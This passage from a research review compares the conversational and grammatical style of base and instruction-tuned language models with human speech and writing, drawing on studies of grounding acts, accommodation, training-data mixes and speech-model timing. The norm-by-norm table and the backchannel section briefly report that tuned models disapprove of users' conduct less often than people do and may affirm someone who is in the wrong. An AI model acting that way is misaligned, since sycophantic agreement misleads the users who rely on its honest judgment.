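| Present participial clauses | "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring" | 2 to 5 times as often |
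| Nominalisations | "destruction", "consumption" | 1.5 to 2 times as often |
| Passives that name no agent | "The model was fitted" | About half as often (GPT-4o) |
| Favourite words | "camaraderie", "tapestry" | Over 100 times as often (both GPT-4o models) |
| Certain obscenities | | Less than a hundredth as often (both GPT-4o models) |

The base Llama models used the grammatical features at rates much closer to people's than their instruction-tuned versions did. Each base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so the register mix of web text can't by itself explain the difference. The prompts also differed, but the tuned models were told to match the text's style, which is unlikely to have made them match it worse.

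Tuned models seem to have their own register, which shares its dense noun phrases with academic writing and its participles with some novels. The shortage of passives suggests that the models aren't simply reproducing academic prose, where passives are common.

The base models' texts were also distinguishable from human ones. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to tell all seven sources apart by their grammatical features, and it labeled only 4.2% of the models' texts as human. Most of its errors were mix-ups between two sizes of the same model. Larger models' writing was no closer to human writing than smaller models' was, so scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

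Other comparisons of tuned models with people give similar results. Nieth and colleagues also found that models overused present participial clauses in nearly every register they tested, including casual conversation. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models editing existing essays removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, even when asked for only minimal edits. Human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

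Tuning may also narrow the range of constructions that models use. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from the headline and the first three words. The journalists used the widest range of syntactic constructions, followed by base models from 2023 and then by newer tuned models. The newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, perhaps to reduce the risk of inventing facts. But they differed from the older models in more than tuning, and they were prompted to write as professional journalists, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing came from tuning.

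### Podcasts fare worse than academic articles

A general shift towards dense writing should do the most damage to texts that are least dense to begin with. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) provides some evidence. It sampled 100 openings of each text type from Reinhart and colleagues' collection, each with the human continuation and one from a tuned model, and tested whether two methods could pick out the human one.

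One method used a program trained to represent an author's style separately from the topic, and picked the continuation closer in style to the opening. The other asked GPT-4o which continuation the original author had written. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Text type | Style program, GPT-4o text | Style program, Llama text | GPT-4o as judge, GPT-4o text | GPT-4o as judge, Llama text |
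| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Podcasts | 100% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Film and television scripts | 95% | 88% | 68% | 91% |
| Blogs | 85% | 85% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 84% | 88% | 67% | 85% |
| Fiction | 70% | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 55% | 73% | 87% |

In academic articles, the models stayed close enough to the author's style that the program did little better than guessing. In podcasts, the human continuation was closer in style to the opening every time. This is what one would expect if tuned models default to a style near academic prose and never fully depart from it.

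A perfect score is somewhat suspicious, though, because podcast transcripts often have odd punctuation, and a model that tidied it up would be easy to identify even without any deeper difference in style. Abbas also tested no base models, so the table can't show that tuning caused the problem. And podcast speech still differs considerably from talk between friends, as discussed earlier.

When GPT-4o judged podcast transcripts, it mistook its own continuation for the real speech in two-thirds of cases. Developers often use AI judges in preference optimisation, and a judge that rates tidy speech as more authentic than real speech could favour models that tidy speech. That would need a separate test, because identifying the genuine continuation is a different task from choosing the better answer.

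### Measuring how far each model shifts

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar experiment with 16 models, in English and Czech. The English texts were 500 samples of modern British writing. Each model received the first 500 words of a sample, and the researchers scored its continuation on Biber's six dimensions.

A person's style also changes over the course of a text. On the first dimension, the later parts of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the openings, so people themselves became slightly more informational as they went on. Milička and colleagues therefore measured each model's shift against this human drift:

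shift = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

Suppose the human continuations average −4 on a dimension, a model's continuations average −10, and the standard error is 0.3. The shift is then 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 standard errors. This number is large because averaging over 500 texts makes the standard error small. The same shift is a little less than one standard deviation of the drift in individual human texts.

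To get a single score for each model, the researchers combined its shifts on all six dimensions:

overall score = √(shift₁² + shift₂² + … + shift₆²)

The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored best in English. It was about as far from the human continuations as the two parts of the human texts were from each other. Most models moved from involved towards informational language. They also became more explicit on the third dimension, using fewer words such as "here" and "later" that depend on a shared situation. An older base model, davinci-002, did especially well on this dimension.

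One memoirist recalls saying "Hope so!" as a kind of apology in advance. Base Llama continued the passage in the same rueful voice: "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line." GPT-4.5 instead described hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving".

Tuned Llama did worse than its base version partly because it failed completely on some texts. The failed outputs clustered around −30 on the first dimension, about twice as far below zero as Biber's academic prose. The average gap between the two versions therefore reflects both a change of style and these occasional failures, and the difference may be much smaller in an ordinary continuation.

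Recent base models may also not reflect human web text alone. Milička and colleagues point out that they may have trained on other models' output, which is unlikely for davinci-002. Even if Llama 3.1 did train on some chatbot prose, it imitated people better than any other model in the test.

However, all the human texts in this experiment were written. Base Llama's success shows that it can continue a memoir or a news report for a page or two, but not that it could take part in a phone call. In the podcast part of Reinhart and colleagues' collection, the models did have to continue speech, but nobody replied to them.

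### Larger shifts in Czech

The models' writing was much further from human writing in Czech than in English. Even the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, and hardly any model did worse than that in English. Part of the gap arises because the Czech test used 676 texts and eight dimensions, which by a rough calculation makes the score about a third larger for a shift of the same size. The rest suggests that models imitate style less well in a language with less training text.

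Of the eight Czech dimensions, the closest to a contrast between speech and writing is the one that runs from spontaneous to prepared language. The models' average shifts on it were fairly small and went in no consistent direction, so the results don't show that models sound more written in Czech. The models did tend to address the reader less and to be more factual, which partly resembles the English result.

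Milička and colleagues also found that none of the base models they tried worked properly in Czech. Most either repeated themselves or switched to English. A Czech speaker therefore can't avoid the assistant style by going back to one of these untuned models.

### Asking questions and showing understanding

A model could get conversational grammar right, down to every contraction, and still misunderstand what someone is asking. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied what they call grounding acts, the conversational moves that prevent such misunderstandings.

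They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said. In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks a clarifying question, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility. A follow-up question asks for new information instead of checking what was already said. Putting "OK" in front helps tell the two kinds of question apart, because "OK, are you happy about the new job?" sounds natural, while "OK, do you mean a head girl?" sounds a little off.

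The researchers took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. Each model message therefore has a human counterpart written at the same point in the conversation.

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The figure averages the drops for the three kinds of act, so clarifying questions, which people rarely asked, count as much as follow-ups. The gap varied, as adding the acts together shows.

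| Conversations | People's messages with a grounding act | GPT-3.5's messages | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 43.8% | 11.8% | 73% |
| English lessons | 32.4% | 17.8% | 45% |
| Appeals for donations | 14.6% | 3.5% | 76% |

In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6% of messages, compared with 12.0%). Some of the other drops come from how the researchers counted. They counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it contained nothing else, so "I see" counts but "I see, that must be hard, and here are some things to try" does not. People typing to each other can send "I see" and then wait, but a chatbot that did this would give the user only those two words, so leaving out some acknowledgements may suit the medium.

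GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these percentages shouldn't be used to describe current assistants. The 2026 test by Sadi and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that models still ask for missing details too rarely, while the one by Kwok and colleagues suggests that they now express more empathy than human supporters do. Neither test measured the same three acts, so they can't show whether the grounding gap has narrowed.

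### Which stage of training widens the gap?

Shaikh and colleagues also trained their own model to see where the gap comes from. They trained Mistral 7B on example conversations, then applied preference optimisation, saving ten versions during each stage. The table compares the final preference-optimised model with the one trained only on examples, on the emotional support conversations. Agreement measures how closely a model's placement of an act matches people's, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The human column shows how well people agree with one another.

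| Measure | People | After training on examples | After preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Agreement on follow-ups | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on acknowledgements | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

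Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation erodes grounding, but for this model the three grounding acts together rose slightly, from 32.6% of messages to 36.0%. Follow-up questions became rarer, while acknowledgements became more common than they are among people. The margins of error are around three or four points, so these changes are uncertain.

The loss of agreement is better supported. Agreement fell fairly steadily over the ten saved versions, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. It also fell by around 40% in Llama 7B models trained on real people's preferences, with both of the training methods tested. The frequency of grounding acts fell by an average of only 7% with one method and 12% with the other. Preference optimisation therefore seems to make models worse at judging when to ask or acknowledge, whether or not they do so less often.

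Training on examples had no clear effect in either direction. But the researchers didn't test the base Mistral model, so the gap could already have existed there. The scarcity of conversation in web text could have caused it, and preference optimisation could then have made it worse.

A better prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to show empathy raised follow-ups from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate. Their placement also improved, with agreement rising from 0.12 to 0.26. However, the model placed the few clarifying questions it added no better than chance.

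### Do tuned models copy the other speaker more?

Researchers have compared many base models with their tuned versions on only a few conversational habits. One is adopting the other speaker's words and constructions, and the result depends heavily on which measure they use.

In the experiment by Blevins and colleagues, models took over one speaker's turns, and base models generally copied the other speaker more than tuned ones did. In one dialogue, a pharmacist said the medicine was on a shelf "over there". The base version of Gemma 27B replied, "Thank you." The tuned version replied, "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" Both are reasonable replies from a customer, but the tuned model introduced something new.

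Blevins and colleagues suspect that base models copy so much because of their training data. A web page often has one author with a fairly consistent style, so a model can predict the page well by continuing that style. In a conversation, the same habit would make the two speakers sound too alike. The researchers did not test this explanation, but if it is right, web text causes the excess copying and tuning partly corrects it.

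Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the everyday dialogues from this experiment and at first appears to find the opposite. Tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the grammatical rules in the previous turn, such as the rule that builds a noun phrase from an article and a noun, while base models reused 14% to 17%. Every tuned model reused more than the people whose replies it replaced.

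However, the tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, which makes them share more rules with almost any sentence, and they also overlapped more with unrelated turns. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same amount of structure, tuned models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a rule than base models. In this comparison, the base models clearly copied more than people did, and three of the eight tuned models no longer differed detectably from people.

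Users see the whole reply, including its extra structure, so the raw overlap better describes their experience. The adjusted figures are better evidence of whether a model tends to copy. Both analyses use dialogues from websites for English learners, and a 40-token limit prevented the long answers that the models give in real chats.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Her measure asks how much more likely one side is to use a feature straight after the other side has used it:

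convergence = P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If a chatbot used negative words in 50% of all its replies, but in 70% of its replies to messages that contained a negative word, it would score 0.20 for negation. The table gives the English averages. The last row covers everyday dialogues and technical support chats between people.

| Who is adapting | Function words | Common nouns |
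| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other | 0.020 to 0.036 | 0.103 to 0.132 |

ChatGPT adapted to its users much more than they adapted to it, and the direction was the same in all eight languages. The noun figures are weak evidence of social adaptation, because anyone answering a question about a database will probably need the word "database". Function words, such as pronouns and articles, depend less on the topic. The conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and there is no equivalent record of people chatting with a base model.

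Instruction-tuned models clearly still respond to the user's language. But a model can pick up a user's nouns and negatives while its default style hardly changes, so it can still answer a casual remark with five paragraphs.

### How tuning could change a model's register

Example answers may be one source of the assistant style, because a person or another model usually writes each one as a finished piece of text. In UltraChat, the collection that Shaikh and colleagues used for this stage, the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of the conversations. A model trained on such examples gets little practice at giving part of an answer and waiting for a reply. However, the amount of this training made no difference to how well Mistral's grounding acts matched people's, which is evidence against example answers being the main cause of that mismatch.

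The way judges compare answers probably matters more. Take the remark from the first section, "I hate Beth!" A friend might well reply, "Why, what's she done?" A judge who sees this beside a warm paragraph with three suggestions has to choose without knowing how the conversation continues. The short question looks unfinished, and its benefit appears only once the user has answered it. Roughly:

value of a reply = how good it is by itself + how much it improves the rest of the conversation

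Judges who rate one reply at a time don't see how the user would respond, which puts replies that ask questions at a disadvantage. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those judges were AI systems, but human judges who see only one turn would have the same difficulty.

That difference of under five points may seem too small to matter much, but preference optimisation can magnify small preferences. In the standard idealised version, training changes a model's probabilities like this:

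P(reply after tuning) ∝ P(reply before tuning) × exp(score ÷ β)

Here the score comes from the judges' preferences, and β sets how close the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model initially asks a short question 20% of the time and gives a full answer the other 80%. If full answers score one point higher and β is 0.5, their odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and short questions drop to about 3% of replies. Real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows how a model could nearly stop doing something that judges only mildly disliked.

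The same process might explain the participles. Judges who like detailed answers may end up rewarding grammar that fits more detail into a sentence, as "-ing" clauses do. This is speculation. Reinhart and colleagues compared models only before and after all their later training, so the density could equally come from the example answers.

Tuning also trains a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, in nearly every situation. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports that tuned models tended to summarise a text or answer questions about it unless a prompt told them to continue it. In terms of the first section's formula for registers, tuning seems to give the assistant's register a high probability even when the context points to a different one. Some researchers now design their experiments to account for this. *Evaluating Large Language Models on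 conversational African American English* (2026) has models continue the transcript of a recorded interview, because presenting the task as a chat might bring out the register that developers train them to use.

There is some direct evidence that this character influences style. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with a short instruction to continue each text and once with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. The model was the same in both runs, so part of the assistant style must depend on the prompt. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because they had to move the instruction to continue the text from the system prompt to the end of the passage.

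Single-turn judging is the best-supported of these explanations for conversational acts, because both the preference data and the training experiments are consistent with it. For grammar, the evidence that tuning has an effect is much stronger than the evidence for how it produces that effect.

### Base and tuned models, norm by norm

The table includes results from earlier sections where they help compare base and tuned models. "Tuned" covers any training after pretraining unless the entry names a stage.

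| Norm or habit | Base models | Tuned models | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical style | Close to the human text they continue | Denser, with more nouns and participles | Strong for written English, where Reinhart and colleagues and Milička and colleagues agree. Weak for casual talk |
| Tact about poor work | Large models already choose much as people do | Match people slightly better, but hedge praise too much | Moderate for tact. No base model took the test that showed the extra hedging |
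| Disapproving of what a user did | Unknown for the same advice requests | Disapprove much less often than people on the web | Strong that the gap exists, moderate that rewards for agreement caused it |
| Expressing doubt | More weakeners than strengtheners when asked about certainty | More strengtheners after preference optimisation | Moderate. The key comparison uses old models |
| Talking about oneself | Probably write as if they had a human past | Usually avoid claiming one, with lapses | Developers' rules are clear, but the base behaviour is an inference |
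| Asking and acknowledging | Unknown | Place these acts less as people do after preference optimisation | Moderate, from small or old models in typed conversations |
| Copying the other speaker | Copy more than people in replies of similar size | Copy less by that measure, but fuller replies overlap more | Moderate. The dialogues were scripted, edited or written for learners |

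## Would different training text change these habits?

To find out what pretraining text contributes to these habits, researchers have to change the text and train again, because a base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining text. Retraining is expensive, so they have mostly used small models, and they have tested knowledge, toxicity and translation more often than social habits. The results suggest that a fairly small amount of conversation in the training text can make a model much better at producing conversation, but it is far less clear that adding more would make an assistant more willing to tell users they are wrong.

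### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained 12 models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens of one kind of English text from HPLT v2. They trained another model on a random sample of the whole corpus. They tested all 13 models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
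| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or a person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

Each row comes from a single model, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The "Spoken" model also trained on each transcript about three times, because the corpus contains fewer than 100 billion tokens of transcripts.

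The researchers then mixed registers in equal shares. A blend of instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative lowered the score slightly, to 47.2%. Adding interactive discussion caused a larger drop, to 46.4%, and adding speech after that made almost no difference (46.5%). Because the shares were equal, each new register also reduced the others' share. Forum text may therefore have lowered the score only by displacing text that was more useful for these tests.

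One of the nine benchmarks, Social IQa, covers social situations. Scores on it barely changed during training, but the narrative model gained about three percentage points, as much as any model trained on a single register. This is plausible, since stories and blogs often explain why people did things. But a question might describe Sam knocking over a friend's drink and list things Sam could want to do next. A model can pick "apologise" from the list and still write an apology that is too formal and impersonal for a friend.

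Myntti and colleagues point out that none of their benchmarks measures poetic ability, so lyrics were bound to do badly. The benchmarks don't measure conversational skill either, so conversational text was at the same disadvantage. A developer who chose training text by these scores would cut forums and transcripts and gain about a point. The study didn't test manners, so we don't know whether the resulting model would be worse at, for example, turning down an invitation.

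### More toxic text, less toxic model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, the filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% while keeping the amount of C4 the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

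| Treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan made the base model more toxic, as one would expect. But after every treatment, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one that wasn't, and the second test showed the same pattern. Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. Strong steering, which produced the 2.6 result, also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Preference optimisation caused hardly any such loss.

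Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store rare concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts have to share. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, they define:

entanglement of concept *i* = largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

When a concept's entanglement is 0, later training can suppress it without disturbing any other concept, whereas at 1 it shares a direction with something else. In a tiny model built to test this, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more training data for it. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also recognised toxic text somewhat better when the models' training text had included 4chan.

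This result counts against the simplest version of Palmer and Schneier's claim about online cruelty, that hostile training text makes the finished assistant hostile. It is less relevant to the rigid avoidance Palmer and Schneier describe, because Li and colleagues measured only toxicity, and a model could score low by avoiding every contentious subject. They didn't check whether the 4chan models became more evasive or agreed with people more.

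By analogy, a model that sees very little casual talk might represent it mixed together with other concepts, making it harder for later training to use. This is speculative, since toxicity may be a much simpler concept than conversation, which differs from writing in dozens of small ways.

### A little speech goes a long way in translation

The most dramatic effect of adding transcribed conversation comes from machine translation. For *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) built systems to translate between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. Their main source of training text was a Nheengatu translation of Brazil's constitution. The first systems also learned from dictionary examples and teaching materials, but not from transcribed conversation.

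The researchers then added 3,408 pairs of matching sentences, 1,156 from transcribed conversation and the rest from dictionaries and school books. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many characters and words it shared with a human version.

| Test text | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, into Nheengatu | 23.1 | 46.8 |
| Conversation, into Portuguese | 22.8 | 49.8 |
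| Legal text, into Nheengatu | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Dictionary examples, into Nheengatu | 60.7 | 60.0 |

Speech made up less than 9% of the final training pairs, and the test conversations came from speakers who weren't in the training data. Tests on written text alone would have shown no change. A model about twice the size was no better at translating conversation into Nheengatu, so increasing the model's size didn't substitute for training on the right text.

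Carraro and colleagues caution that they didn't test the speech pairs separately from the other additions. Nheengatu also has no settled spelling standard, and the transcripts follow their own convention, so part of the gain may come from learning how the transcribers spell. The score measures overlap with a reference translation, so it would hardly reflect whether a refusal sounded curt.

The study shows the difference between default and capability. When the researchers put a tag in front of conversational sentences, the speech score rose by another 2.3 points, while the legal score fell slightly. However, the tagged model scored only 26 on speech when the tag was missing. It had learned to translate conversation, but did so only when a tag marked the input as conversation.

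### Teaching "uh-huh" after pretraining

Developers can also leave pretraining unchanged and fine-tune a model on transcribed conversation afterward. Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, using models that included Llama 3 and Qwen 3, both with 8 billion parameters. They used about 150,000 utterances in each of two languages. The English data came from the Switchboard calls and from dialogues in which one person guides another round a map, and the Japanese data came from a conversation corpus.

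Before this training, Llama 3 produced almost no backchannels or fillers when it continued a dialogue. Afterwards, the models generally used more of them and a wider variety. Their continuations were also closer to what the speakers had actually said, with one exception on one measure in Japanese. The models' internal representations of words like "uh-huh" formed clearer clusters, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had begun to distinguish the different uses of these words.

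Ordinary next-word prediction worked about as well as training a model specifically to predict when the speaker would change, so plain transcripts may be enough. However, Wang and colleagues did not have a large panel of listeners judge the results, and they tested generation on held-out parts of the same corpora. Models can also put "uh-huh" in the wrong place, as they did in Mayor and colleagues' simulated calls, so more frequent backchannels are a fairly weak sign of better conversation.

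### How much recorded talk is available

*People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) lists the main collections of two-person English conversation. Fisher has about 1,960 hours of phone calls, and Meta's Seamless Interaction has more than 4,000 hours of pairs talking in person. Only part of Seamless Interaction is naturalistic, and in that part the pairs chatted after receiving a card with a topic. With Switchboard, CANDOR (850 hours of video calls) and some smaller collections, the total is about 8,000 hours.

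The conversations that Bastani and Modarressi selected contain about 11,500 words an hour. At that rate, 8,000 hours would give roughly 90 million words, or 120 million tokens, which is about 0.4% of even the small "Spoken" class in HPLT v2. These collections are big enough for fine-tuning but too small to make much difference in the pretraining of a large model.

Speech models can learn from audio, including the pauses and overlaps that transcripts mostly leave out. Some are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time, as people do.

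### What speech models do in a pause

Bastani and Modarressi tested five speech models, one of them with two pause settings, on real conversations. In the first test, they took 176 lively sessions from Seamless Interaction and gave each model the conversation up to a moment when the speaker had paused but was about to carry on. The listener in the recording had waited, and the model could either wait or speak. In the second test, the speaker had finished and the model had to reply. The last column compares the typical number of words in the model's reply with the number the person used.

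| Listener | Silent at the pause | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the speaker resumed | Words in a reply, relative to the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in the recording | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Moshi (full-duplex) | 39% | 29% | 30% | 0.8 |
| PersonaPlex (full-duplex) | 22% | 34% | 38% | 3.9 |
| GPT Realtime (default setting) | 2% | 17% | 81% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% | 2.6 |
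| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% | 1.1 |

GPT Realtime, Gemini and Grok almost always spoke. They relied on a separate detector that requests a reply after a short silence, so their low silence figures reflect that set-up rather than a decision by the model. With a detector that also uses the meaning of the words, GPT Realtime stayed silent slightly more often (5%), but its replies usually arrived several seconds after the speaker had resumed. The full-duplex models sometimes stayed silent, but when they spoke, they cut in much faster, partly because they were often already talking.

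Most of the models were still long-winded, so having to speak aloud doesn't by itself fix the length of the Beth answer. The test used the August 2025 version of GPT Realtime and didn't include newer systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Live. The human column also contains some labelling errors. When people listened again to 20 of the pauses labelled silent, they heard a backchannel in seven.

### Good timing is not the same as good manners

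A model can get much better at timing without changing how it treats people. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on for PersonaPlex on about 2,000 hours of Fisher calls. The add-on predicts when a listener would say "uh-huh" or "yeah" and makes the model say something similar. Raters gave these backchannels 4.37 out of 5 for appropriateness, compared with 4.34 for real ones and 3.77 for real ones moved to random points.

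By this test the problem looks solved, though the raters heard only 35 short clips in each version and gave fairly high ratings even to random placement. The add-on also made PersonaPlex wrongly take the turn more often, in 63% of a standard set of pauses from real conversations, up from 44%. Nobody checked what the model was agreeing to. A well-timed "yeah" after "So I told her it was all her fault" could still encourage somebody who was in the wrong.

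Timing can carry social meaning, as when people pause for a long time before refusing. In Bastani and Modarressi's test, Gemini typically took 1.7 seconds to begin a reply, so a caller used to talking with people might mistake slow processing for reluctance. GPT Realtime took about half a second, which avoids that problem but gives no warning of a refusal. To follow the human norm, a model would have to vary its delay according to what it is about to say.

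The right timing also depends on the kind of conversation. For *TURNBENCH*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 154 conversations of six types. Speakers produced about five backchannels a minute in casual talk and three in arguments, where they interrupted more. The 14 systems they tested mistook harmless listener noises for interruptions most often in casual conversation. Most other corpora in their comparison cover a single type, so a model trained on one of them would have few examples from which to learn how timing varies.

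People may want an assistant to behave differently from how they behave with each other. For *DuplexGen*, people read a user's words a few at a time and chose when an AI should stay quiet, give a backchannel such as "uh-huh", or speak up. They wanted more backchannels in tutoring and interviews, and more interruptions in negotiation and social chat. On average, a model trained on 2,400 recorded Switchboard conversations predicted these choices less well than one trained on 240 utterances labelled with the choices. Training on both usually worked best, so recordings may be a good foundation even though they don't show what people expect from a machine.

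### Asking a text model to write the missing talk

Since recordings are scarce, one shortcut is to have a language model turn written dialogues into spoken ones. *DuplexGen* does this with GPT-4.1. In one example, a line about explaining "an insurance term to a client" became a remark about "insurance stuff", with a "you know" and a repeated "I".

When GPT-4.1 rewrites written dialogue as speech, it can add only what it has already learned about how people talk. If written text has given it a mistaken idea of talk, the new training data will repeat the mistake. Counting fillers is a weak check on the result, because the prompt included an instruction to add them. The rewriting also keeps the same sequence of events, so if the written dialogue has no misunderstanding or awkward refusal, the spoken version won't have one either.

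*DuplexGen* avoids part of this problem because human judgments guide when its AI speaks. But the judges only read text, so they couldn't respond to tone or the length of a pause. It might be better to use rewriting to change only surface details of real conversations, such as names, so that the disagreements and changes of subject still come from people.

### Consent and the people who get recorded

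Recording real conversations requires the speakers' consent, an issue that developers using web text have mostly been able to ignore. According to Bastani and Modarressi, the participants in Seamless Interaction were paid adults who gave informed consent, and reviewers removed flagged content. The organisers also told participants to avoid personal details. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed much of the self-disclosure a model would need to learn from, so even an unscripted corpus can contain few admissions of private worries.

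Consent from the speakers doesn't cover the people they talk about. If a friend says "I hate Beth!" on a recorded call and explains why, Beth hasn't consented. Changing her name may not be enough if the story identifies her. Another risk is that a model can copy the speakers' voices. Bastani and Modarressi cloned participants' voices to ask test questions but didn't release the clones. Jiang and colleagues' licence forbids cloning. Licences may also limit who can use the data, and the one for Seamless Interaction excludes commercial use.

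The speakers are an unusual sample of people in everyday conversation. Fisher and CANDOR, like Switchboard, pair strangers and give them a topic. Jiang and colleagues hired voice actors, pairing people who already knew each other where possible. Strangers who are being recorded have good reasons to be agreeable and no shared past to argue about. A model could learn excellent timing from these recordings, but they would contain few examples of how siblings refuse each other a favour. Including more families and friends would help, but it would also make the privacy problem worse.

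### Do people want a more human style?

Even if developers could solve all this, users might not thank them. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human-like a text sounds by asking a small language model which introduction suits it best:

score = log [P("he said" or "she said", then the text) ÷ P("it said", then the text)]

On a scale of how human-like text is, "Hello!" scores above zero because it is more likely to come from a person than a thing, and computer code scores below zero. Across more than 400,000 examples in five collections of rated answers, the replies people preferred were slightly less human-like than the ones they rejected, with a largest gap of about 4%. For greetings, the preferred replies were more human-like, but the difference was not significant.

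Cheng and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human-like and had people compare it with the original on 500 prompts. Participants preferred the less human-like version in 40% of cases and the original in 36%, not a significant difference. Those who preferred the less human-like answers found them shorter and more informative. One participant disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry" because it doesn't feel anything.

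This is weak evidence against talk-like assistants, because the score isn't a good measure of talk. Typical rejected replies opened with phrases like "No problem, I can help you with that!", which sounds like customer service. A friend's "Why, what's she done?" would probably also count as human-like, but it is short and has no false sympathy. Many of the prompts also asked for information or help with code, where few people want a chat. In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, readers preferred models' tactful feedback to people's, so preferences probably vary with the task.

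Cheng and colleagues also found that chatbots' answers scored higher than ordinary web pages but lower than people's answers to the same prompts. They conclude that the human-like tone comes from later training rather than from web text. That is plausible, but they compared web pages with replies to users, and anyone replying to a user will sound more personal than a web page. Comparing the chatbots' replies with a base model's replies would have been fairer.

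### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies compared models that differ only in how much unscripted talk they learned from and then tested their manners. Such an experiment would start with one web corpus and replace part of it with transcripts, say 0%, 0.5% or 2.5% of the tokens. The total amount of text would stay the same, as would the model's size and the later training. At least two further models would need other replacements:

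- Scripted dialogue, to check whether any benefit comes simply from text laid out in turns.
- Prose accounts of the same conversations, to check whether it comes from what people talked about rather than how they talked.

The researchers would test every model before and after tuning, with and without a request for a conversational style. They would compare the models' replies with people's spoken and typed replies, and look at when each habit appears as well as how often.

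| Norm | Test | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness | A user shares poor, average and excellent work | Whether the hedging stops when the work is excellent |
| Disagreement | A user describes a quarrel in which they were at fault | Whether the model objects as often as friends do, and how it leads up to it |
| Hedging | Questions that people answered aloud in recordings | Whether the hedge falls on the doubtful part of the answer |
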